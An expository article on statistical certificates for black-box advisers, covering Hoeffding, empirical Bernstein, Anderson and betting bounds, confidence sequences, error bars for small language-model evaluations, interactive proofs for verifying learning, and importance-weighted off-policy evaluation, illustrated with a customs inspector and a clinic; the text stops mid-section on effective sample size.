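# Statistical certificates for the quality of recommendations: what sampled outcomes can and cannot show

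## What a statistical certificate claims and what it assumes

A statistical certificate is a bound on how well a decision-making system performs, or on how often it fails. It is computed from a sample of the system's outcomes by a procedure with a stated maximum chance of error. The mathematics is older than machine learning. Clopper and Pearson published exact limits for an unknown proportion in 1934, and Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality behind the simplest certificates in 1963. These tools are interesting now because people take advice from systems whose reasoning they cannot follow, and a certificate gives them grounds for relying on such a system, or for refusing to, without examining how it works.

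Suppose a customs office at a large port relies for advice on a system that nobody there understands. The system reads each container's shipping papers and X-ray scan, then recommends either opening the container or letting it pass. A million containers come through in a year. To decide whether to trust the recommendations, the chief inspector can pick containers at random, note the recommendation for each, and have officers open all of them, including those the system would let pass. She scores each recommendation 1 if it was right (open, and there was contraband; pass, and there was none) and 0 if it was wrong.

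In the field's terms, the adviser is a policy, which is a fixed rule, possibly random, that turns a situation into a recommendation or action. Its value is the average outcome it would produce over a stated population of cases, here the share of the year's containers on which it would be right. The inspector is the verifier, the person or body that must decide whether to trust a policy without understanding it. Her sample is a direct trial because its outcomes come from running the policy being tested.

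She may also have the office's files from earlier years, when officers decided for themselves what to open. If she uses these files to certify the adviser, the officers' old practice is the logging policy, because it produced the records, and the adviser is the target policy. The files have no outcome for any container the officers let through unopened. Using them also requires importance weights, which correct for the difference between the two policies. Many papers call the logging policy the behaviour policy and the target policy the evaluation policy. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses these names and defines the task as finding a mechanism that takes a confidence level, 1 − δ, and returns a lower bound on the policy's performance. This definition fits direct trials equally well. The permitted chance of a false bound is δ, which is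 0.05 at 95% confidence.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Write p for the adviser's value and p̂ for the share of right recommendations in a random sample of n containers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

This is the one-sided form, which is usually the one that matters to a verifier, since nobody minds if the adviser turns out better than its certificate. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states the corresponding upper limit on p and converts between the two by swapping the roles of 0 and 1. A verifier who wants both limits at once replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). The outcomes can be any scores between 0 and 1, and if scores run from a to b instead, the margin grows in proportion to b − a.

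Call the margin ε and solve for the number of cases:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln(20). To bound the success rate within 0.01, the inspector therefore needs ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 containers. To bound it within 0.05, she needs about 600. If she opens 600 and finds the adviser right on 570 of them, or 95%, she can certify a value of at least 90%. The same success rate in 15,000 containers would let her certify at least 94%. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra containers than narrowing the margin this much. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence at the five-point margin raises the count only from 600 to about 1,400. Sharper inequalities reduce these counts when the adviser is seldom wrong.

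The average settles down like this for two reasons. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so no single container can move the average by more than 1/n. And when the draws are independent, nothing pushes them all the same way, so lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancel. For a sample of 600 to overstate the adviser's success rate by five percentage points, thirty more recommendations than expected would have to come out right.

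The proof turns this into a number. Take the total excess of the scores over their expected sum, multiply it by some positive number s, and take the exponential. Independence lets one split the expected value of this exponential into a product of n separate factors, one for each container. For scores between 0 and 1 each factor is at most exp(s²/8), by a lemma that Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches t times its average with probability at most 1/t, then limits the chance of a total excess of nε or more to exp(ns²/8 − snε). The best choice of s is 4ε, which leaves

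exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ gives the margin above. The chance of a large overstatement falls exponentially with the number of cases. For a five-point overstatement, it is at most 5% with 600 containers and at most 0.25% with 1,200.

### Why neither the adviser's complexity nor the population's size matters

The sample size n depends only on the margin and δ, so the inspector opens 600 containers whether the adviser is a single rule about cargo weight or a neural network with a trillion parameters.

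Once the adviser is fixed, every container in the population in effect carries a hidden mark, 1 if the adviser would be right about it and 0 if not. (If the adviser is partly random, the mark is a probability between 0 and 1, and the argument is unchanged.) The inspector is only estimating the share of marks that are 1. Two advisers with the same marks are therefore equivalent for her purposes, even if one is very simple and the other is too complex for anyone to understand. *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994, a reprint of the 1963 paper) derives its bounds from little more than the endpoints of the range in which each outcome must lie.

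Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves a bound of this kind for the error rate of a classifier, a policy that sorts cases into two classes. The theorem covers every classifier and every distribution of cases. Langford describes the procedure as a game in which a "Learner" tries to convince a "Verifier". The learner commits to a classifier before seeing the test examples. The verifier then counts the classifier's errors on those examples and evaluates the bound. Langford calls this an interactive proof of learning, after the protocols in computer science by which one party convinces another of a fact. With only a few hundred examples, the verifier can be convinced without looking inside the classifier or understanding how it works.

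A classifier's complexity affects the margin only if the verifier does not use a fresh sample. Langford also derives bounds for a classifier judged on the same examples that the learner used to choose it, and in those the margin depends on the classifier. In one version, the longer the classifier's description in a language fixed beforehand, the weaker the guarantee.

The size of the population doesn't matter either, which tends to surprise people more. A million containers don't need a bigger sample than ten thousand, because a randomly picked container carries a 1 with probability p in both cases, and the sampling error comes from chance variation in the 600 draws.

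The inspector will not open the same container twice, so her draws are not strictly independent, because each one slightly changes what is left. As Bardenet and Maillard recount, Hoeffding showed that results of this type for draws with replacement also hold for draws without replacement, so the same inequality applies whatever the population size. A later correction by Robert Serfling takes population size into account and shrinks the margin by a factor of roughly √(1 − n/N), where N is the number of cases in the population. For 600 containers out of a million, the difference is negligible. If only 2,000 containers came through in a year, the margin for 600 would fall from 5 points to about 4.2. A verifier can safely ignore the correction, because doing so only makes the margin wider.

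### What 95% means

The inspector has a certificate that the adviser is right at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliably the certification method avoids false certificates. It is not the probability that this particular adviser is right at least 90% of the time, and treating it as one has practical consequences.

The 95% describes how often the procedure produces a true bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes the definition that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which concerns how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value in repeated sampling, whatever that value is. The paper distinguishes this procedure from the particular interval that one sample yields. The adviser's value is fixed, and only the inspector's choice of containers is random. If she repeated the sampling many times and computed a bound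 from each sample, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. The bound she actually has is either true or false. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes the same point and adds that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, a condition people easily forget.

Here is how the wrong reading could hurt. Suppose a thousand firms submit advisers, and the inspector tests each on 600 containers and approves those with a certified value of at least 90%. Suppose also that 980 of the thousand are in truth below 90%. A bad adviser gets through only when its bound is false, which happens at most 5% of the time, so she should expect up to 49 bad advisers among those she approves. Even if all twenty good ones pass, about seven in ten of her approved advisers could be bad, each with a valid certificate at 95%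 confidence. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious and would in practice let through fewer, but nothing in the guarantee promises that.)

To get from the certificate to a probability about this adviser, she would need to know how common good advisers are among those that reach her. Statisticians call such knowledge a prior distribution. With it, she can compute a Bayesian credible interval, which can be read as a probability about this adviser. But the prior is an extra assumption that the certificate doesn't need, and it may be hard to defend for a system that nobody understands.

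The confusion is common among professionals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found questionable interpretations in studies that tested other people's understanding. One study from 1999 presented as correct the statement that the interval shows where the true mean is likely to lie.

### The assumptions

Five things have to hold for the inspector's bound to mean what it appears to mean.

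1. The draws are independent. This is the step that turns the expectation in the proof into a product. A simple random sample without replacement serves equally well, for the reason Hoeffding gave. Langford, whose running example is a classifier that predicts rain, considers independence a reasonable approximation for days that lie well apart, and insists that anyone applying the theory has to judge the matter case by case.

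2. Outcomes lie within known limits. With scores of 0 and 1 this is automatic. With outcomes in money or years of life, somebody has to name a largest and a smallest possible value before the calculation can start, and the margin grows with the distance between them.

3. The policy is fixed. The inspector tests one adviser, chosen before anyone saw the sample, and it is that same adviser that goes into use. If she instead tries several on one sample and keeps the best, she has to pay for the choice: Maurer and Pontil give the version for a finite set of candidates, in which ln(1/δ) becomes the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by δ. For a thousand candidates and a five-point margin, that takes her from 600 containers to about 2,000.

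4. The sample comes from the population of use. The bound concerns the average over the cases from which she drew. If she draws from this year's containers at this port, then this year's containers at this port are what she has certified.

5. The outcome measure records what matters. Her score treats a missed crate of rifles and a missed crate of untaxed cigarettes as the same error, and a needless inspection as no better than either.

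A verifier at a port can largely secure the first three assumptions herself by using her own random number generator, choosing a bounded score, and keeping a sealed copy of the adviser. The other two are claims about the world, which careful sampling cannot establish. Langford writes that independent draws from the distribution are the only unverifiable assumption he makes. This is correct within his model, because the model defines the error rate over the same distribution that supplies the examples and counts as an error whatever the labels mark as one. The verifier has to establish separately that her test cases represent the cases in which she will use the adviser, and that her score identifies real errors.

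Even when all five hold, the certificate concerns an average, not any single recommendation. Suppose one container in ten is refrigerated, and the adviser is always right about ordinary containers but right about only half of the refrigerated ones. Its value is 95%, so the inspector's certificate of at least 90% is true, yet for a refrigerated container the advice is no better than a coin toss. If she had named refrigerated containers as a separate group in advance, she could have computed a bound for them alone, but her sample of 600 would include only about 60 of them, which gives a margin of 16 points. To get a five-point margin, she would have to open 600 refrigerated containers, and the result would still be an average over that group.

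## How many direct trials a guarantee needs

With Hoeffding's inequality, the inspector must open about 15,000 containers to bound the adviser's success rate within one percentage point. Later bounds require far fewer when the scores vary little, as they usually do for a good adviser. For an adviser that is right about half the time, no method can do much better than Hoeffding's inequality.

### Telling two coins apart

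Coin A lands heads with probability 1/2, and coin B with probability 1/2 + ε. A verifier receives one of them, tosses it n times and must decide which it is, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever coin it is. If heads represents a correct recommendation, the verifier is deciding whether an adviser exceeds a 50% threshold by ε. Anyone who could bound a success rate to well within ε could also tell the coins apart, so a bound that precise needs at least as many trials as telling the coins apart.

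Over n tosses, B produces nε more heads than A on average. Chance moves either coin's count by about √n/2, its standard deviation. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tosses, B's expected lead is 10 heads and the chance variation is about 16, so the count is nearly useless. With 10,000 tosses the lead is 100 and the variation 50. To hold both errors to 5%, the lead has to reach about 3.3 standard deviations, and solving nε = 3.3 × √n/2 gives

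n ≈ 2.7/ε²,

or 27,000 tosses. Halving ε quadruples the number, because the lead grows in proportion to n and the variation only in proportion to √n.

A cleverer analysis of the same tosses will not help. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two fully specified alternatives compares how probable each one makes the data, and for coins this comparison depends only on the number of heads. A rule based on Hoeffding's margin would take about 42,000 tosses to do the same job. The best possible rule therefore saves about a third of the tosses and leaves the 1/ε² in place. (The inspector's 15,000 containers are fewer than either figure because they only set the margin at one point. An adviser that is really right 51% of the time would get a bound above 50% in only about half of all such samples. If she wants good advisers to pass reliably, she has to budget for more.)

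Chance variation is largest when the probability of heads is near 1/2, so a difference of 0.01 is easier to detect between coins that rarely land heads. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.011, 600 tosses are enough to tell the coins apart, because the first will seldom show more than two heads and the second will seldom show fewer than three.

### Using the variance of the scores

Hoeffding's margin is the same for all these coins because it depends only on the range of the scores. A bound that also uses their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can be much tighter. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an adviser that fails half the time and about 0.001 for one that fails once in a thousand cases.

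Bennett's inequality, from 1962, gives a margin for the case where the verifier knows the variance:

√( 2 × variance × ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / 3n.

The inspector doesn't know it, since it depends on the failure rate she is trying to find. Maurer and Pontil get around this by proving a separate bound on the standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true one exceeds the sample's by no more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). They put this limit into Bennett's inequality and give half of δ to each of the two statements, so that the chance of either being false is still at most δ. If q is the true failure rate, q̂ the rate in the sample and V the sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

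q ≤ q̂ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1).

This is the empirical Bernstein bound. The 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from having to estimate the variance.

Suppose the inspector opens 15,000 containers and finds the adviser wrong on 15. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 0.0007 and the last term about 0.0006, so the margin is 0.0013, compared with 0.01 from Hoeffding's inequality. She can therefore certify a failure rate of at most 0.23% instead of 1.1%. To get the smaller margin from Hoeffding's inequality, she would have to open about 900,000 containers, nearly the whole year's traffic.

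The empirical Bernstein bound still depends on the square root of n, which Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, call "unavoidable to some extent". It only multiplies that term by a standard deviation, which may be small. Its last term can also make it looser than Hoeffding's bound when the sample is small. With 30 errors in 600 containers, the empirical Bernstein margin is 3.9 points and Hoeffding's is 5, but with 3 errors in 60, the margins are 22 and 16. For plain counts of right and wrong, the exact binomial limits of Clopper and Pearson are tighter than both (about 0.15% for 15 failures in 15,000), so the empirical Bernstein bound is most useful when scores can fall between right and wrong.

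### Anderson's bound

Graded scores need a different method. Suppose the inspector scores each recommendation by the share of the duty owed on the container that the office would collect by following it. In a sample of 600, the scores average 0.45 and none is above 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the full 0.05 and certifies an average of at least 0.40. A bound that T. W. Anderson published in 1969 certifies a higher average on such a sample by first bounding the whole distribution of scores.

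For each possible score x, let F(x) be the share of the year's containers that score x or less. The curve of F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) illustrates that the average score is the area above this curve. If many containers score badly, the curve is high at low scores and the area above it is small.

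The inspector can't see F, but she can draw a curve from her sample, a staircase that rises by 1/600 at each observed score. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true curve is nowhere more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the staircase. This margin equals Hoeffding's, 0.05 for 600 containers, but it holds at every score at once.

So she raises the staircase by 0.05 everywhere, capping it at 1, the largest possible share. The result is the worst distribution compatible with the inequality, and the area above it is a lower bound on the average. Raising the staircase is equivalent to rescoring the best 5% of the sample, 30 containers, as zero. None of the 30 scored above 0.6, so this lowers the average by at most 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and she can certify 0.42. If all 30 had scored 1, the average would have fallen by the full 0.05, giving Hoeffding's bound.

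She did not have to assume that scores above 0.6 are impossible. A lower bound of this kind requires a lowest possible score but not a highest one, which helps when outcomes are sums of money with no natural maximum.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality makes the band slightly wider than necessary. Phan and colleagues report that, with the exact width, Anderson's bound is strictly tighter than Hoeffding's for every sample of three or more at confidence levels above 50%. They also find that it is usually much tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound, unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large. The sample with 15 failures in 15,000 is an exception of this kind. To bound a failure rate from above, Anderson's method rescores the lowest 1% of the sample as failures. These containers all scored 0, so the margin is the full 0.01.

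Anderson's band has the same width everywhere, which wastes some of the information in the sample. If one draws n scores from a continuous distribution and sorts them, the heights of the true curve at those scores behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the curve's shape. Learned-Miller and Thomas therefore simulate many sets of such heights, compute the worst average for each set, and take the level that 95% of these averages do not pass. The resulting intervals are about as narrow as the usual ones that assume normality. But Learned-Miller and Thomas proved the guarantee only for a family of two-valued distributions and left the general case as a conjecture. Phan and colleagues proved the guarantee for a related family of bounds. One of these bounds is never looser than Anderson's, and for scores of 0 and 1 it matches Clopper and Pearson's. A verifier who has to state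 a maximum chance of error should use a proved bound, even if the conjectured one has held in every simulation so far.

### Betting against a value

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives bounds from a betting game. Suppose someone claims the adviser is right exactly 90% of the time. The inspector starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim, one container at a time. If she makes a lot of money, the claim was probably false.

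Write m for the claimed value and X for the next score. Before opening the container, she chooses a stake λ, and afterwards her wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m).

With m = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a right recommendation multiplies her wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so she can't make money on average, however she chooses her stakes. She may change λ as she goes, as long as each stake depends only on containers she has already opened and can never put her in debt.

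Under an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that her one unit ever grows to 1/δ units in a fair game is at most δ. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the target is 20 units. If she had a 6% chance of reaching 20, she could quit at that moment and end with at least 1.2 units on average, which is impossible because a fair game can't raise her average above the one unit she started with.

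So if her wealth reaches 20 units, she rejects the claim of 90%. She plays the same game against every other value of m in parallel, and the values she hasn't rejected form her confidence set. The set excludes the true value only if her wealth reaches 20 units in the game against that value. That game is the only fair one, so this happens at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the adviser is right on 190 of the first 200 containers. The inspector's wealth in the game against 90% is then 1.05¹⁹⁰ × 0.55¹⁰, or about 27. She rejects 90%, and also every lower value of m, because the same stakes earn more against a lower m. She has certified a value above 90% with 200 containers, while Hoeffding's inequality required 600 at the same success rate.

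At a stake of λ = 1, each error would cost the inspector 90% of her wealth, and she would eventually go broke against an adviser that is right 95% of the time. A poor stake cannot raise the chance of a false certificate above δ, but it can make her inspect more containers than necessary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend stakes that are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores so far, so that the inspector bets more when the scores vary little. They also show that Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to a game with the odds slightly against the bettor, which partly explains why it is loose. In their simulations, the betting intervals were narrower than both Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein intervals, most clearly for lopsided scores with low variance.

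The method also doesn't require full independence, only that the expected next score, given everything seen so far, equals the adviser's value. Its practical disadvantages are that the bound has no simple formula, so a computer has to run the games over a fine grid of values, and that the bound depends somewhat on the order in which the containers came. For right-or-wrong scores and a sample size chosen beforehand, the exact binomial limits are slightly better. With 10 errors in 200, they would certify about 91.5%. But they don't extend to graded scores, and they aren't valid if the inspector stops early.

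### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary 95% bound no longer limits the chance of a false certificate to 5% if the inspector opens containers one at a time, recomputes the bound after each, and stops as soon as it reaches 90%. Suppose the adviser's true value is 89.9%. Any certificate she stops with is then false. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being false, but she computes up to hundreds of them and stops at the first one that wrongly reaches 90%.

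For normally distributed averages and intervals that miss exactly 5% of the time at each look, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one miss to about 19%. If sampling and checking continue indefinitely, the chance rises to 100%. An ordinary margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations of the average from the true value shrink slightly more slowly, so eventually one exceeds the margin. Hoeffding's margin is wide enough to delay this for a very long time, but it does not prevent it.

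The remedy is a confidence sequence, which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over an unbounded time horizon. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that it differs from an ordinary bound in where the words "for every" appear. With an ordinary procedure, for every n, the bound at n is true with probability at least 1 − δ, whereas with a confidence sequence, the bounds are true for every n together with probability at least 1 − δ. So, with at least that probability, the bound is true when the inspector stops, whatever her reason for stopping.

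Betting bounds already have this property, because Ville's inequality bounds the chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. In the example with 200 containers, the inspector did not have to fix that number in advance. She could have checked her wealth after every container and stopped when it passed 20, or continued for another month because the result was disappointing. She can even keep the best bound she has reached so far.

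The extra freedom need not widen her bounds much. If she tunes a constant stake in the Hoeffding version of the game to a planned sample of 600, the bound at the 600th container is exactly Hoeffding's, and she also gets valid, though wider, bounds at all other times. Bounds that stay tight however long she continues have to be a little wider than the ordinary ones. The best rate at which they can shrink is √(log log n / n), and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that log log n is only about 5.2 when n is the number of atoms in the universe.

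### Choosing among many candidates

A confidence sequence accounts for checking one adviser's results repeatedly, but not for testing many advisers. Suppose a firm builds 1,000 worthless advisers, each just below the port's threshold, and tests every one at the 5% level. About 50 will pass by luck. If the firm submits one of these with its test results, the inspector will see a correctly computed certificate and won't know that the firm tested 999 others.

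The remedy is the correction already given for keeping the best of several advisers, which here means dividing δ by the number of candidates. The chance that at least one of 1,000 bounds is false is at most the sum of their individual chances. If each has a 0.05/1,000 chance of being false, all of them hold with 95% confidence, including the bound for whichever candidate the firm likes best. At a margin of 0.01, this raises the number of containers needed from about 15,000 to about 50,000, or to about 84,000 for a million candidates. The firm can test every candidate on the same sample, because officers who open a container learn what every candidate should have recommended.

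Maurer and Pontil give an empirical Bernstein version, in which each candidate's margin depends on its own sample variance. If the winner out of 1,000 candidates was wrong on 15 of 15,000 containers, its certified failure rate is 0.38%, compared with 0.23% had it been the only candidate. They also cover infinite families, such as all the settings of a model's adjustable parameters. For these, the bound replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how varied the family's behaviour can be on 2n cases, and its constants are worse. Complexity, which didn't matter for a single fixed adviser, therefore widens the margin.

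All these corrections depend on the firm honestly reporting how many candidates it tried. A firm that tried 1,000 can report ten, and the inspector could not tell from the winner's scores. The inspector can avoid this problem by taking a sealed copy of the winner and testing it on containers sampled afterwards. Because this tests a single adviser fixed before the containers were sampled, 15,000 containers are enough, however many candidates the firm tried.

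### Error bars on small test sets

The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models, which have far fewer cases. Expert-written questions can be expensive, and some benchmarks have only a few dozen. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from an imagined larger population and recommends error bars based on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, so the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For answers scored right or wrong, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the fraction of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

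Miller is more concerned about questions that are not independent. Some reading tests ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. On one such test, DROP, allowing for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error. About a ninth as many independent questions would have given the same standard error. An inspector who opened every container on a few randomly chosen ships would have the same problem.

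Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. In his example, two models answer the same questions, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the 5% significance level. With plausible values for how much scores vary and how closely the two models' scores agree, this takes about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The number of questions again grows as 1/ε², so detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many.

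Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It fails most obviously when a model answers every question correctly. Then p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even if the test had only three questions. To measure the problem more generally, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%.

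Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the standard normal-approximation interval. The first, the Wilson interval, also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard error from each candidate value instead of from the sample, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when every sampled answer is correct. The second is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand. With grouped questions, only a Bayesian interval that modelled the grouping had the right coverage at every size they tried. They agree that the normal approximation is fine when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute.

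There is little dispute about large tests. On small ones, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger case, though a verifier should be careful about what their simulations establish. They average over true accuracies drawn from the uniform distribution, which is also the prior of their Bayesian intervals, so these intervals were bound to do well on average. (When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones.) A statistical certificate has to hold whatever the model's true accuracy is, and good average performance does not ensure that. Bowyer and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval too conservative, and it may be for a researcher comparing models. But a verifier who has promised a maximum chance of error needs the extra width to keep that promise. With 100 questions, even a guaranteed bound leaves considerable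 uncertainty, since Hoeffding's margin is 12 points.

### Distance from the best policy

A certificate that the adviser is right at least 90% of the time does not show whether the inspector could have had an adviser that is right 99% of the time. The shipping papers and scans may contain too little information for anyone to do better than 91%, or there may be a better adviser that the firm didn't find or kept for another customer. Testing this adviser on more containers can't settle which is true, because that depends on advisers she hasn't tested.

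If she has reason to believe that some adviser in a given class makes no errors, then an adviser's distance from the best in that class is its own failure rate, which she can bound as before. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) makes this point about learning problems with a perfect solution, where a verifier can check a proposed solution with on the order of 1/ε² random examples, however large the inputs are.

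Usually no adviser in the class is perfect, so the inspector needs an upper bound on the best one's success rate. If the class has only 1,000 advisers, she can test them all. For an infinite class, the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that advisers in the class can label in every possible way. Finding a nearly optimal adviser takes on the order of d/ε² examples. If checking the firm's work takes that many, she could use the same examples to train an adviser herself.

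The firm might be able to help the inspector, even if she doesn't trust it. Take the class of advisers that open every container heavier than some cutoff. The firm says the best cutoff is wrong 10% of the time, and supports this with two claims about a certain weight: 10% of all containers are lighter than this and hold contraband, and 10% are heavier and hold none. Any cutoff at or above that weight misses all the light contraband, and any cutoff below it opens all the heavy innocent containers, so every cutoff is wrong at least 10% of the time. The inspector only has to check the two proportions on her own random sample to find out whether the firm lied about them.

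Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) formalized this kind of exchange in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. An untrusted prover proposes a policy and claims that it is within ε of the best in a class. The verifier has her own random examples and may question the prover. She must accept an honest prover's good policy and, with high probability, reject any policy that doesn't meet the claimed standard, whatever the prover tells her. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the aim is for her to do this with far fewer resources than running the learning algorithm from scratch would take.

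Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes she can check with fewer samples than learning requires. For an extension of the cutoff class with many cutoffs, her sample grows roughly with √d, while learning needs a number proportional to d. She needs fewer because she only has to check a description, not produce one. Learning how containers are spread over d categories takes about d samples, but checking someone else's description of the spread takes about √d. If d is 10,000, learning takes some multiple of 10,000 samples and checking takes some multiple of 100.

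They also prove that the saving is not always available, because for another class verification takes as many samples as learning does, up to a logarithmic factor. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) shows that for classes of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random samples, whatever the prover does. This limit comes from uniformity testing, the problem of deciding from samples whether d outcomes are all equally likely. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes Mutreja and Shafer's work as implicitly reducing this problem to the verification of such classes. A verifier that needed fewer samples could then be used to test uniformity with fewer, which is known to be impossible.

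A prover can reduce the computation a verifier needs, as well as the data. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) gives a protocol for *data attribution*, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The prover does the intensive calculations and the verifier repeats a small random subset of them, which reduces the verifier's computation from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε².

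In the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, each example comes with a label that shows how every policy in the class would have done on it. Opening a container provides such a label. But a doctor who gives a patient a drug doesn't see what would have happened without it, so records of this kind can't be used to score a policy that would have chosen differently.

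## Guarantees from records of someone else's decisions

Testing a policy directly means acting on its recommendations, which can be too costly or dangerous before anyone knows how good they are. Thomas and colleagues mention online marketing, where a bad policy only loses money, and automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol as examples. But hospitals and companies keep extensive records of past decisions, and off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate the value of a target policy that has never run.

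A record shows only what followed the action the logging policy took, so the verifier learns about the target policy mainly from cases where the logging policy took the action the target policy would have taken. These are not a fair sample of all cases, and she has to correct for that.

### Importance weights

Suppose a clinic treats an infection with an old drug and a new one that is in short supply. A computer randomly assigns each patient the new drug with probability 1/5, and the clinic notes who recovers within a week. A firm then proposes a rule that gives the new drug to patients over 60 and the old one to everyone else. The clinic has 1,000 records, half of them for patients over 60.

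Of the 500 older patients, 100 got the new drug, and 70 of those recovered. Of the 500 younger patients, 400 got the old drug, and 320 of those recovered. The other 500 patients got the drug the rule would not have chosen. If the clinic averaged only the records that match the rule, it would find a recovery rate of 390/500, or 78%. This is too high, because younger patients recover more often and make up four-fifths of the matching records but only half of the patients.

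The importance weight of a record is the probability of its action under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The rule always gives older patients the new drug and the lottery gave it to them one time in five, so an older patient who got it has a weight of 5. A younger patient who got the old drug has a weight of 1/(4/5), or 1.25, and everyone else has a weight of 0. The weighted recoveries come to 70 × 5 + 320 × 1.25 = 750, and dividing by 1,000 gives 75%. This is halfway between the two groups' recovery rates of 70% and 80%, as it should be.

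To see why this works in general, write b(a|x) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, π(a|x) for the same probability under the target policy, and r(x,a) for the average outcome. In situation x, the weighted outcome of a record is on average

Σₐ b(a|x) × [π(a|x) / b(a|x)] × r(x,a) = Σₐ π(a|x) r(x,a).

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the average outcome the target policy would produce. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples of records. The cancellation requires overlap, the condition that b(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0.

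The same argument covers a patient whom the clinic treats for many days, with a new decision each day. The record is now a trajectory, and its probability is a product of two kinds of factors: the policy's probability of choosing each action, and nature's probability of each change in the patient's condition. Nature's factors are the same under both policies, so they drop out of the ratio, and the importance weight is

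w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / b(a_H|s_H)],

where s₁ to s_H are the patient's conditions, a₁ to a_H the actions, and H the horizon. The verifier doesn't need to know how the disease works. She multiplies each trajectory's return R, its total outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, by w. The average of this importance-weighted return over the logging policy's trajectories τ is

Σ P_b(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) R(τ),

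which is the target policy's value.

The verifier does need to know the logging probabilities. A computer that chooses actions at random can supply them, but when a doctor has used her judgement, the verifier has to estimate them, and if she does so wrongly, all her weights are wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds that the final estimate describes what would happen under the target policy only if some causal assumptions hold. The main one is that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, which is often doubtful for medical records.

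### Effective sample size

The clinic has 1,000 records, but half of them have a weight of zero and the rest count unequally. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

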